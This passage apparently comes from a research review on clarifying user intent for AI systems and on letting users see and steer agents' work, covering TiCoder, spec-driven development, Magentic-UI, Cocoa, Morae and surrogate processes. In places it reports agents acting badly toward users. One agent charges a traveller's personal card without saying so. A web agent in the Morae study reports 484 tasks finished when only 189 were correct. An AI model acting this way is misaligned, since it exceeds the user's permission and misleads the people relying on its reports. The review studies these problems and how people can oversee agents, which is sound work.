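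If a participant writes 3, TiCoder keeps the programs that return 3 for that list and removes every correct program, since those return 0. Any wrong answer has the same effect. Every correct program gives the right output for the input being tested, so an answer that rejects the right output or accepts a wrong one eliminates all of them, and later answers can't bring them back.

The risk of deleting the correct programs grows with each question. If a user answered one question in ten wrongly, and the mistakes were independent, the correct programs would be kept through five questions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they aren't sure about. A system could also lower a program's rank instead of deleting it, so that later answers could make up for a mistake.

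Pass or fail questions don't remove the problem either. The test with the list 1, 2, 4, 6 showed the right output, but Fakhoury and colleagues suspect that people might not have noticed the error if it had shown 3. Reading an answer takes less work than producing one, and people can easily approve a wrong answer that looks plausible.

### The simulated result

Fifteen people can't judge hundreds of problems, so the team also ran TiCoder with a reference solution standing in for the user. They used 427 problems from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, another collection of Python problems. Seven models, from small open ones to GPT-4, each generated 100 programs and 50 tests per problem. The team measured first-answer accuracy, which is how often the top-ranked program passed hidden tests.

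The paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions when the simulated user supplied the outputs, but averaging its table of results over all seven models and both collections gives about 34. The four older or smaller models gained about 44 points, while GPT-3.5-turbo and the two versions of GPT-4 gained about 20. When the simulated user only answered "pass" or "fail", the average gain was about 26 points.

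Better models gain less from TiCoder's questions, partly because their first answers are already closer to the best result it can reach. TiCoder only selects among the 100 programs a model writes, so it fails when none is correct. On MBPP, GPT-4-turbo wrote at least one correct program for 86.9% of the problems. Its first answer was correct 69.8% of the time without questions and 85.7% of the time after five, which is close to that maximum. However, the simulated user never made a mistake, and Fakhoury and colleagues describe these results as an upper bound for real users.

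When GPT-4's prompt included all of the hidden tests and asked for a program that passed them, its first answer was correct for 80.9% of the MBPP problems and 70.4% of the HumanEval ones. With no tests in the prompt, TiCoder reached 81.6% and 76.1% after a single simulated pass or fail answer. The comparison isn't quite even, because TiCoder chose from 100 programs, but it suggests that tests help more when used to filter programs than when included in the instructions, since a model may ignore a test in its prompt, while a filter removes any program that fails.

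### Preferences that no computer can check

For most goals outside programming, a computer can't check the result. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas, 2023) tests whether a similar approach still works there. A language model interviewed users by inventing borderline cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open ones. The domains included recommending things to read and moral judgements. The researchers then measured how well a model could predict each person's decisions on new cases. The interviews were often more informative than prompts the users wrote or examples they labelled. Users said the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they had not thought of.

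Borderline cases work here for the same reason that an evenly split test works in TiCoder. In the flight example from *SPEAR*, a question such as "Would you leave at 6 a.m. to save $150?" settles a trade-off that "affordable and convenient" leaves open. Unlike in TiCoder, a model then has to generalise from this flight to others, and it may do so incorrectly. But one careless reply only shifts its estimate of the person's preferences and doesn't eliminate every suitable flight.

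### From tests to formal contracts

Lahiri calls the wider research programme intent formalization, the automatic translation of what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. He places these specifications on a spectrum, with tests at one end because each covers a single input. Next are code contracts, which are conditions that the computer checks whenever the program runs. For the second reading of "remove duplicates", a contract would require the result to contain every number that appears exactly once in the original list, and no others. Logical contracts, in languages such as Dafny, let a program called a verifier prove, before the code runs, that it meets the contract for every possible input. At the far end are specialised languages whose specifications are complete enough for a computer to generate code from them. A Microsoft system called 3DGen translated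 written descriptions of 20 standard network formats into such a language and produced verified programs that read those formats.

Stronger specifications cover more behaviour, but they are harder for a person to check. Lahiri describes a Dafny contract that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers rated the contract "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, because the contract did not require every shared element to appear in the result.

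An automated check caught the mistake using tests whose outputs are known to be right. It checks whether a specification is sound, meaning that it accepts the right outputs, and complete, meaning that it rejects wrong outputs, which the check creates by altering the right ones. The Dafny contract was sound but incomplete. Lahiri acknowledges that the check needs a source for these tests, and that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Even the most formal specification therefore depends on someone judging particular cases correctly, and half of the people who had to supply the output for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 got it wrong.

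*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) tries to make the link from request to specification easier to trace. Its system splits a written request into separate requirements, writes tests for each, and uses the failed tests to find which clause of the specification to repair. This should help correct errors in translating the request, but it won't reveal a requirement the user left out, because the system would have no test or clause for it.

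The evidence for the programme comes mostly from benchmarks. On a collection of real bugs in large Java projects, conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool missed. That is useful for an automatic check, but it misses most bugs. The open problems Lahiri lists include programs that change stored data, programs that do several things at once, and requests to change existing software, where the goal includes keeping most of the current behaviour.

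### Writing the specification first

Many programmers already use a less formal approach called spec-driven development. The user and an agent write a specification in ordinary language, usually followed by a design and a list of tasks, and the agent writes the code from these documents. GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro are two of the best-known tools. Unlike chat instructions, a specification remains after the session ends, so colleagues and other agents can read it. Lahiri sees the approach as complementary to his own, because a computer can't check code against ordinary prose.

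*Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a guide that promotes the method to practitioners, refers to controlled studies in which human-refined specifications cut errors by up to 50%. An independent experiment at York University in Canada came close to that figure, but only for one kind of specification. For *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) divided 72 people who had taken a software requirements course into three groups. Each person used ChatGPT to write one of two Python functions. One function had to suggest meeting times that "respect typical working hours" and avoid existing events, a description that leaves a good deal open.

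The first group started prompting straight away. The second filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group's template also asked for conditions that must always hold, things the program must never do, edge cases, and rules for choosing between equally valid results. The researchers ran each program on 33 hidden tests. The shorter template reduced failures by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%. Failures caused by unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5%.

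People in the third group still wrote their answers in prose. They benefited from having to decide matters that the description had left open, while arranging the request under headings helped little by itself. Participants without such explicit requirements overestimated how well their code would do by about 23 percentage points, whereas those who used the longer template wrote better code and judged it more cautiously.

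The hidden tests give some reason for caution, because the researchers wrote them from the task description and rules they considered plausible, so a participant could choose a sensible rule and still fail. Many of the tests also covered edge cases and tie-breaking, which the longer template asked about. In a second phase, the researchers added a requirement, such as no Friday meetings starting after 15:00. Programs with explicit specifications were then more likely than those without to break something that had worked before, though each one broke less.

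In practice, people often leave the writing of a specification to an agent. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for this kind of development, and analysed discussions on Reddit and 266 public software projects. Agents drafted most of the specifications, and most of the people who used the tools read the drafts only in part or had another agent review them. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, one prompt for a specification read only "you can write the spec". The study found acceptance criteria in 86% of the specifications, but students had added 14% of the specifications to the project in the same step as the code they described, so there is little sign that those specifications guided anything. Onagh and Nayebi's result is about people who wrote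 down their own decisions, so it gives no reason to expect the same gain from a document that an agent fills in and nobody reads closely.

Most of the practitioners told Agarwal and colleagues that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team that compared the two approaches found that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that companies charge for when people use their models) and took about twice as long. After months of working from specifications, the team reported that it could not prove the code was any better. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) offers exploratory evidence from 114 projects that better specifications go with better code, but this may be because careful developers produce more of both.

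Specifications and code also end up disagreeing, and Agarwal and colleagues describe two ways this happens. Suppose a specification says that a user's session expires after 30 minutes. If the agent writes code that allows 60, it has violated the specification. If the team later decides on 60 and updates only the code, the specification is out of date. A check can show that the two disagree but not which is wrong. These checks are even weaker when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, because a single misunderstanding can end up in all three.

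Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the benefit of a specification may come less from the document than from the thinking users do to write it before they hand over the work. They propose an experiment comparing people who write a specification and give it to the agent, people who write one but withhold it, and people who write none. Onagh and Nayebi controlled statistically for how people prompted, but no group in their study wrote specifications that were withheld from the model. If the thinking explains most of the gain, a good set of questions would work as well as a specification.

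### Describing the structure as well

The makers of these tools generally advise people to describe what the software should do, not how to build it. But in the projects Agarwal and colleagues examined, 77.6% of specifications included implementation details. *Skeleton Coding* (Golatkar, Achille and colleagues, 2026) argues that such details are sometimes necessary, because the number of tests a program needs depends on its structure.

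They prove this with an artificial case in which two designs each allow 1,024 programs, only one of them correct. In the first design, each test rules out at most one wrong program, so the user may need 1,023 tests. In the second, each test rules out half of the remaining programs, so ten tests are enough. By TiCoder's measure, every test of the first design would score close to zero. The agent usually chooses the design, so a user can't know in advance how many tests will be enough.

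Golatkar and colleagues propose that users write a code-like "skeleton" that names the parts of the program, the data each part takes and returns, and the rules each must follow, while the agent fills in the rest. They tested this with four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On two benchmarks, tests and descriptions of behaviour raised the average share of hidden tests passed by at most 9.4 percentage points over a plain request. Structural specifications raised it from 71.7% to 89.2% on one benchmark and from 29.0% to 74.2% on the other. Skeletons also did better than prose design documents, even when the documents were four to seven times as long as the shortest version. However, overly detailed skeletons made the smaller models perform worse.

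The experiments favour skeletons in one respect, because the researchers derived each specification from a finished, correct program. The skeleton therefore contained design decisions that were already known to work. A real user would have to make those decisions, and someone who types "Write a TODO app" because they can't program can't make them. Most of the team works at Amazon Web Services, which sells Kiro, so independent tests would be valuable.

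### Goals that resist this treatment

Two programs can return the same results for every input even though one is slow, expensive to run or almost impossible to maintain. Golatkar and colleagues show that output tests can't distinguish such programs. If only 30% of the programs that behave correctly are easy to maintain, no number of tests will raise the chance of getting a maintainable one above 30%, so the user has to ask for maintainability in some other way.

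Side effects that nobody thought to test are harder to deal with. A TODO app can pass every test of adding, editing and deleting tasks while sending each user's tasks to an outside company. TiCoder would not catch this, because it asks only about differences between the candidates' outputs. It also misses mistakes that all the candidates share. In the earlier example, a user asks for completed tasks to disappear and later needs a record of them. If every candidate deletes the tasks, every relevant test scores zero and TiCoder never asks about the deletion. The longer template in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment suits this problem better because it asks people what the program must never do, but they can list only the dangers they think of.

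Tone and taste are difficult for a different reason. The user who wants a toast for Taylor could supply an earlier toast as an example, but the model would have to guess whether the user liked its length, its jokes or its warmth. A computer can't test a toast by running it, but another language model could judge drafts against an instruction such as "warm but not sentimental". Golatkar and colleagues' analysis of informal rules shows that if the wording allows a draft the user would dislike, even a perfect judge will accept it. More precise wording would help, but a user who recognises the right tone only on hearing it can't write that wording in advance. That user will do better to choose from several quite different drafts.

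## How can users see and steer the way an AI works?

An AI system might build a working TODO app that sends the user's tasks to an outside company. The user needs some view of how the system does its work to discover this, and some control over that work to prevent it. Process alignment therefore matters even when the system produces exactly what the user asked for.

### When the right result is not enough

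In *SPEAR*'s example of the expired company account, the agent books a suitable flight with the traveller's personal card and reports only that the flight is booked, so the traveller doesn't know that they paid for it themselves. The agent treated permission to book the flight as permission to choose how to pay. Checking the flight's price and times would not have revealed the problem.

Speed is another reason to care about method. An AI may be able to use either a slow, capable model or a fast, weaker one, and the user may not know which they prefer until they see what the fast one can do.

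The sources an AI uses matter too. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) asked people to use an agent to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. One participant noticed that the agent was not taking the prices from the aquarium's official website, but accepted the answer anyway. The prices may have been right, but the participant had less reason to rely on them.

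Sometimes people want to do part of the work themselves. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, interviewed nine doctoral students about using AI in their research. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers, but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas came from reading and trying things out, so "the process is as helpful as the final result". Another worried about losing a sense of ownership if an AI made the important decisions. Similarly, someone learning to program may want to write part of the TODO app by hand.

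### Means and control

A user can find an AI's method acceptable (means alignment) without having a say over particular steps (control alignment), and the reverse. For example, GitHub Copilot has a setting that blocks suggestions matching public code, which lets programmers rule out a method they object to but gives them no say in how Copilot writes its other suggestions. An artist who changes the prompt halfway through making an image controls a step of the process, but may have had no objection to the original method.

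A rule about means takes little attention because the user sets it once, but it covers only what the user thought of. The traveller could have told the agent to charge only the company account, and the agent would have had to stop when the payment failed, but someone who never imagined that the account might expire would probably not have made that rule. Control over particular steps can deal with surprises like this if the user is paying attention when they happen or the agent stops to ask.

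### Settings and stages of generation

The simplest control is a setting that the user chooses before the system starts. Midjourney users, for example, can change the "chaos" parameter for the next set of images but not while the images are forming. The interface also lacks feedforward, information about what an action will do before the user takes it, so people have to learn the setting by trial and error. Trial and error is a small nuisance with pictures, which take seconds to make and are easy to discard, but it would be a poor way to learn the settings of an agent that spends money.

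PromptPaint lets users swap prompts while an image is forming. If someone replaces "a lighthouse" with "a candle" a third of the way through, the second prompt guides the remaining steps, but the first has already begun to shape the picture. PromptPaint can also blend two prompts, as a painter mixes colours. Terry and colleagues class blending as a form of specification alignment and swapping as process alignment.

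Few illustrators would think of replacing a picture's subject a third of the way through, and the user still can't tell exactly what such a swap will do. Surrogate processes are meant for cases like this. Agents that use ordinary software are easier to follow because people already know what it means to open a website, fill in a form or pay for something.

### Editing the plan

An agent can list its planned steps before acting. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, does this for tasks such as browsing the web, running code and handling files. The user sees a numbered list in ordinary language and can rewrite the steps or type a comment asking for changes. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan. Mozannar and colleagues chose ordinary language because people can read and edit it easily, although a plan written as a computer program could express more complicated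 procedures.

In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a charger for a Microsoft Surface laptop. The request is clear, but the agent might plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger. Correcting the plan takes a few seconds, much less time than correcting the purchase would.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can make good use of such an opportunity. In the study, 248 people worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as buying currency, paying off a credit card and planning a trip to Japan. Depending on the condition, people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither. Those involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. Those involved in execution saw each action before the agent took it, and could let it proceed, give written feedback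 or specify a different action.

The agent's original plans were flawed in three of the six tasks. One kind of flaw arose because the agent was designed to turn each main step into a single action. A step to buy euros and sell dollars might therefore produce only one of the two transactions unless the user noticed and split it.

Being involved helped people repair imperfect plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the results. However, it also took a lot of mental effort, made them less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

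He and colleagues also expected that working on a plan would make people better judges of it. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to give a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted something correct or distrusted something faulty. Involvement didn't improve calibration at either stage. The researchers suggest that wrong plans still sounded plausible, which misled people into trusting the agent.

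The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, and no participant could lose real money. A newer agent would probably make fewer planning mistakes, but the remaining ones might be just as hard to notice. Editing a plan therefore works best for adding what the user already knows, as in the charger example, and is less dependable for finding the agent's errors.

### Changing the plan as the work proceeds

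When a user approves a plan before work starts, they know the least about how the task will go. Cocoa, a document editor for researchers with a built-in agent, lets the plan change during the work. The user highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes a list of steps. Each step has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the user, and the agent stops when it reaches one of the user's steps. The user can run the whole plan or one step at a time. They can also edit the output of a step, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list, before the agent uses it in the next step. If the user changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

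Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chatbot that ran on the same agent. Sixteen researchers used both systems to work on unfinished questions from their own projects. The table gives their median ratings on a five-point scale and the share of each roughly 25-minute session they spent on different activities.

| | Chatbot | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to steer | 3 | 4 |
| Easy to use | 4.5 | 4 |
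| Useful overall | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Time reading output | 54.1% | 33.6% |
| Time planning | 17.4% | 21.5% |
| Time editing output or doing steps | 3.1% | 15.2% |

The differences in steering, reading and editing were statistically significant, and the others were not. Nobody rated the chatbot easier to steer. Participants accepted most of what the agent proposed, editing 28 of the 86 steps and reassigning 15. Some ran one step at a time so that an early mistake would not spoil later steps. Others let the agent continue while they checked its earlier work, since they could still change it.

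Cocoa gave researchers more control than a chatbot did without being noticeably harder to use, but they didn't find its results more useful. The chatbot had no editable plan, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain in control came from the plan and how much from being able to edit each step's output.

Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own research. In the lab, most people had given every step to the agent, some because they were curious about what it could do and others because they had little time. During the week, the seven did more steps themselves, including close reading, developing arguments and working out what was new about their project. They had volunteered to continue, so they probably liked Cocoa more than most people would. Their behaviour still suggests that people want to do more of their own work than short lab sessions indicate.

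### Pausing at choices

The user and the agent may not know about a choice until the agent reaches it. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart. Several flavours cost the same, and the agent picks one without mentioning the others.

Peng and colleagues studied this problem with people who are blind or have low vision and so can't easily watch what an agent does on the screen. Four people used a web agent for a week and gave it 576 tasks that it could in principle have done. The agent reported finishing 484 but had finished only 189 correctly. It had made a mistake in 113 of the others. In the remaining 182 it had gone ahead without knowing what the user wanted, either because the request lacked details such as a travel date (107 tasks) or because several options fitted it (75 tasks).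 The researchers later interviewed the participants about some of these tasks. In 95% of the cases where the agent hadn't clarified what they wanted, the participants hadn't realised they had a choice. Sighted people who leave an agent to work in the background would presumably miss many of the same choices.

The team then built Morae, an agent that pauses at such points. It has to avoid stopping too early as well as too late. If it asked about flavours before searching the shop, it couldn't say which ones were cheapest. At each step, Morae therefore works as follows:

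1. It carries out any actions that it needs to reveal the options, such as sorting the products by price.
2. It asks itself questions about the request and the current page, such as whether several products match. If no answer points to an unclear choice, it carries on.
3. If there is an unclear choice, it checks whether it has enough information for the user to decide. If not, it collects more, such as flavours and ratings.
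4. Once it has enough, it pauses and shows the options as a short form that works with a screen reader.

Peng and colleagues tested this on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a pause. An agent succeeded at those only if it paused at exactly the step the researchers had marked, and at the rest if it finished the task without pausing. The table compares Morae with two simpler versions of the same agent and with Operator, a web agent from OpenAI.

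| Method | Success when a pause was needed | Success when no pause was needed | Share of pauses that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% |
| Questions at every step, without planning | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| OpenAI Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% |

Telling the agent to pause helped little, as does telling a model to ask for clarification. Morae was the best at pausing when the user had a real choice to make, but worse than Operator at finishing tasks that needed no help. The published rates imply that it interrupted roughly four in ten of those tasks unnecessarily, compared with about two in ten for Operator. Morae succeeded on 55.2% of all 256 tasks and Operator on 53.1%, so Morae's main advantage was the kind of mistake it made. A missed pause can leave users with a product they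 didn't want and no idea that they could have had another, which is worse than the moment they lose to an unnecessary pause.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and the basic agent on which the team had built Morae. With Morae they completed more tasks, chose options that better matched their preferences and felt more in control. The sample is small and the agents are from 2025, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well newer systems work. The choices Morae has to notice would still arise with any agent that shops or makes bookings for someone.

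### Approving actions

Some systems ask for permission before certain actions, even when the user's preference isn't in doubt. In Magentic-UI, developers label each kind of action in advance. The agent can do harmless things, such as scrolling down a page, without permission, but it must always ask before doing anything the developers consider irreversible, such as uploading a file. Clicking a button could be either, so a separate language model checks each click to determine whether permission is needed. The user sees the proposed action and approves or rejects it.

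This resembles the part of Horvitz's rule about how bad a mistake would be, but it leaves out how confident the agent is about what the user wants. That makes sense for decisions that belong to the user, such as which card to charge.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Most had recently used some kind of AI agent. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium prices. Participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but half saw no need to approve adding something to a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan when they had requested the revision themselves. Two thought the number of approvals was about right, and another two preferred too many requests to too few.

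However, five of the 12 wanted the agent to ask more questions when a request was vague. One of them had seen no need to approve the shopping cart but wanted the agent to ask about budget and diet before recommending restaurants. So people seem to mind interruptions less when the question gives them something to decide. Four also wanted a third choice besides approving and rejecting an action. For the traveller, a useful third choice would be to approve the flight but pay another way.

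An approval request also lets users catch only the problems it shows them. If the agent had asked, "Book this flight for $350?", the traveller would have said yes and still paid with the wrong card. To prevent this, the request needed to name the card and explain that the company account had expired.

### Agents that run for a long time

Users are likely to watch less of an agent's work the longer it runs. Several people who tried Magentic-UI said they would want to run it in the background while they did something else, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose". Users can interrupt Magentic-UI at any point, take over its browser and hand it back. Participants did this when the agent was slow or had made a mistake, such as looking up weekday prices for someone who had asked for a weekend.

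To interrupt, though, a person has to notice that something is wrong. Two participants found it hard to work out what the agent had done while they were away. Four wanted to change a step the agent had finished and rerun the work from there, as Cocoa allows. Running time may be a useful warning sign. On web tasks, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds when it succeeded and 237 seconds when it failed, so an interface could alert the user when a task takes much longer than usual.

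The agent can also interrupt the user to ask for help, and even occasional help may improve its results considerably. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 questions that required web searches, files or code. On its own, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. When a language model played a user who had a human-written method for solving each question, the agent answered 51.9% correctly, although it asked for help on only 10% of the questions. This simulated user was unusually well informed and always available. It also supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when the agent had none, so the gain doesn't come entirely from the agent's requests for help.

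Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing many harmless ones. Suppose an agent asks for 40 approvals a day, five of them for payments, and the user now reads only one in four. The user will approve about three-quarters of the wrong payments without reading the requests. If the agent asked only about the five payments, and the user read all five requests, they would have a chance to stop every wrong payment. Extra requests can therefore make the user less safe.

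The studies of Magentic-UI, Cocoa, Morae and plan-then-execute agents can't show how quickly people tire of approval requests and stop reading them. Magentic-UI's participants complained about unnecessary approvals within an hour, but an hour is too short to show whether they would stop reading. Cocoa's users had a week, but they were searching for papers and had no risky actions to approve. Measuring approval fatigue would require logs of people's decisions over months of use, with occasional faulty requests to test whether they were still reading.

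Users can reduce the number of approval requests by giving standing permission, such as "Book flights under $400 without asking me each time". This replaces repeated control over a step with a rule about means, so the user again has to foresee what it will cover. *SPEAR* describes how such a rule can also develop without anyone deciding on it. Suppose the traveller lets the agent use their personal card once because the company account isn't working, and plans to claim the money back. On the next trip the agent suggests the same card, and the traveller accepts because it is convenient. After a few more trips, the traveller is regularly lending their employer money and filling in forms to recover it. The agent asked every time but never mentioned that the company account was working again.

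## What is a surrogate process?

A surrogate process describes an AI system's work at a level the user can follow and change. Hardly anyone can usefully intervene in the computation inside a neural network. Terry and colleagues point out that researchers needed significant effort just to explain how a single-layer network learns modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of a clock face. But people can often control what a system does without understanding it at the lowest level.

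### Working backwards from a result

A surrogate process is a simpler way of producing an AI's result, or something close to it. The AI first produces the result in its usual way, and a second procedure then works backwards from that result to find the surrogate process. The user edits the surrogate process, and the system uses the edited version to make a new result. Terry and colleagues introduced the term in 2023.

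A surrogate process usually comes after the work and describes a method that the AI may not have used, whereas in Magentic-UI and Cocoa the agent writes an editable plan first and then follows it. Agreeing on a method afterwards suits output that is easy to replace, such as a spreadsheet column, but it wouldn't help the traveller whose agent has already charged the wrong card.

The name comes from surrogate models, simple models that imitate complicated ones. Terry and colleagues give the example of LIME, a 2016 technique for explaining a machine-learning model's individual decisions. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula to those answers. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the formula might show that the applicant's debts counted most against them.

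The formula helps a person understand the decision but not control it. If a bank employee thinks debts count too heavily and reduces their weight in the formula, the bank's model will still reject the application. A surrogate process must be controllable as well as simple, so it needs a way to turn the user's edits into a new result.

Some recent work on explanations adds this kind of control. In *Editable XAI* (2026), the explanation is a tree of rules that the user and an AI can both edit. The tree makes its own predictions, so changing a rule can change them. The user can ask the AI to improve the rules' numerical thresholds or the tree's structure, and can limit how far the new version departs from the current one. The AI's version appears beside the user's, with a list of what the AI added, changed or removed, and the user can accept all or part of it.

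### Average mission length

Terry and colleagues base their account of surrogate processes on a spreadsheet tool that Liu, Sarkar and colleagues built at Microsoft Research and described in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023). The user types a request in a panel beside an Excel sheet. The tool sends the request and the table to Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code. Codex writes a short Python program, and the tool runs it and puts the result in the sheet. The user never sees the program.

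Liu and colleagues built a tool for people who know what they want but not how much detail to give, a problem they call abstraction matching. "Calculate average mission length" may be too vague, and few spreadsheet users could write the Python themselves. Example commands help little, because a person who reads that an assistant can answer "What's on my calendar tomorrow?" can't tell whether it could also check their boss's calendar. The tool translates the program that Codex writes back into plain-language steps, which show the user how to ask for the same thing reliably.

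In their example, a journalist called Sherry has a table of astronauts. One column gives each person's total hours in space, and another lists their missions, separated by commas. She asks the tool to "calculate average mission length", and a new column appears with some cells empty. Below her request, the tool shows two steps. The first creates a column called "Mission Length", and the second reads "column 'Space Flight (hr)' divided by count 'STS' from column 'Missions'".

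Codex counted missions by counting occurrences of "STS", NASA's label for space shuttle flights. This method misses every flight on another spacecraft. The following table applies it to three astronauts from the data in Liu and colleagues' study.

| Astronaut | Hours in space | Missions | Times "STS" appears | Result | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Adamson | 334 | 2 | 2 | 167 | 167 |
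| Joseph Acaba | 3,307 | 2 | 1 | 3,307 | 1,653.5 |
| Neil Armstrong | 205 | 2 | 0 | empty | 102.5 |

Sherry realises she can count missions by counting commas and adding one. She rewrites the second step accordingly and clicks a button. The tool joins the steps into a new request, and Codex writes a new program from it. The tool then derives new steps from that program for Sherry to check.

Sherry could tell from the empty cells that something was wrong, but she needed the steps to find out what. Across the 23 astronauts in the study's data, the faulty method leaves three cells empty and puts a wrong number in three more, including Acaba's. Someone who noticed only the empty cells might fill them in by hand and keep the wrong numbers.

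### How the tool turns code into steps

The tool derives the steps by program analysis, which means that it examines the structure of the code according to fixed rules. The same code therefore always produces the same steps. The analysis has three stages:

1. The tool breaks the code down into a tree of operations and works out what kind of data each one handles. It needs to know this because Python uses the same notation for different things. For example, square brackets can select a column from a table or a character from a piece of text.
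2. It translates the tree into a small set of spreadsheet operations, such as choosing rows or adding a column, and drops details that matter only to Python.
3. It gives each operation a phrase and arranges the phrases as steps. A series of operations on one thing becomes a series of instructions, such as "select column Missions" and then "calculate count STS". An operation that combines two things, such as a division, becomes a single description.

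Each step has to be clear to a person and also work as a command to Codex, and these aims sometimes conflict. Programmers call a piece of text a "string", and Codex responds well to that word, but most spreadsheet users don't know it. Liu and colleagues chose "text" after checking that Codex interpreted it consistently. Python counts positions from zero, so a request for "the item in position 1" could produce the second item. The tool adds one to such numbers before showing them to the user and subtracts one before sending them back to Codex.

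The rules cover only common operations for analysing tables, so they can't handle loops, for example, or programs that define their own functions. In the study, participants who were supposed to see the steps made 159 requests, and the tool failed to produce steps for 13 of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model could write the steps instead. It could describe a much wider range of code, but it might describe some of it wrongly.

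### The round trip

Editing a step is useful only if Codex follows the steps, so Liu and colleagues tested whether Codex could reproduce a program's result from unedited steps. They collected spreadsheet questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. For each question, Codex wrote a program, the tool turned it into steps, and Codex wrote a second program from those steps. The researchers then ran both programs and compared the outputs.

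The outputs matched for 85.7% of 126 such requests, and for 84.8% of 191 requests that people typed during the user study. Both figures leave out requests for which the tool couldn't produce steps. The programs themselves were identical less often, in 58.7% and 72.8% of cases, partly because Codex sometimes added lines that didn't change the output.

When a user resubmitted the steps unchanged, the result changed about one time in seven. So if Sherry corrects one step and the column changes, she can't be sure her correction caused every difference. Reading the new steps should help, since the tool derives them from the new program.

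A good result on the test is also weak evidence that the steps are informative. Suppose the tool repeated "calculate average mission length" as its only step. Codex was set to vary its answers as little as possible, so it would nearly always write the same program again, and the tool would do extremely well on the test. But Sherry would never learn that the program was counting "STS". A more direct test of control would change one step, for example by replacing "STS" with "Apollo", and check that the output changed only as expected.

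### What spreadsheet users did with the steps

Liu and colleagues then compared two versions of the tool with 24 people, 12 for each. One version showed steps derived from the code. The other gave established advice on writing prompts, encouraging people to break the task into steps of their own, state what sort of result they expected, and check that the request didn't depend on outside knowledge. Everyone did three tasks: finding how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, calculating average mission lengths, and marking houses that met three conditions.

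All the participants completed all three tasks. The averages were as follows.

| | Steps derived from the code | Prompting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Time for all three tasks | 32 min 38 s | 27 min 51 s |
| Requests needed, Super Bowl task | 3.17 | 2.33 |
| Requests needed, astronaut task | 3.50 | 3.33 |
| Requests needed, house task | 4.50 | 2.42 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, including those in mental workload and usability ratings. With 12 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference, but all four averages favour the advice. Participants also talked through their work aloud, which makes the times hard to interpret. The study had no third group without help, but in an earlier informal trial of a version with neither steps nor advice, five people typically reworded a failed request only twice before giving up, so the advice was probably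 a strong baseline.

The two groups did respond differently when the tool got something wrong. People who saw the steps moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the house task, where Codex often checked only one or two of the three conditions. People could see from the steps that the answer was partly right, so they built on it. This also helps to explain why they made more requests. People who had only the advice were more likely to discard a partial answer and reword the whole request. In the two longer tasks, they started over 10 times, compared with 3 times for people who saw the steps.

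The overall difference in how people rewrote their requests was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but that figure probably overstates the certainty because the test treats every rewrite as independent, when all of them came from 24 people who each had their own style. The two researchers who classified the rewrites also initially agreed on only 57.3% of them and settled the rest by discussion.

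The Super Bowl task shows most clearly what the steps could reveal. Codex often counted the three games that New Orleans had hosted instead of the one that its team had won. Three is a believable answer, and nothing in the sheet would look wrong. One participant read the steps, "saw that it picked from the 'Host City'", and told the tool to use the column of winners. Another edited the step directly. Seven of the 12 people with steps picked up wording from them that they could reuse in later requests, and four thought the steps would be useful as a record of how a result had been calculated.

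Participants, especially those who didn't program, also said that the steps made them trust the results more. The study can't show whether that trust was justified, because everyone ended up with the right answers. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so people could check many results by eye. Participants expected the steps to be more useful with larger tables, which seems likely, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. More than half of the participants were at least moderately experienced programmers and may have found a phrase like "divided by count 'STS' from column 'Missions'" easier to follow than most people would.

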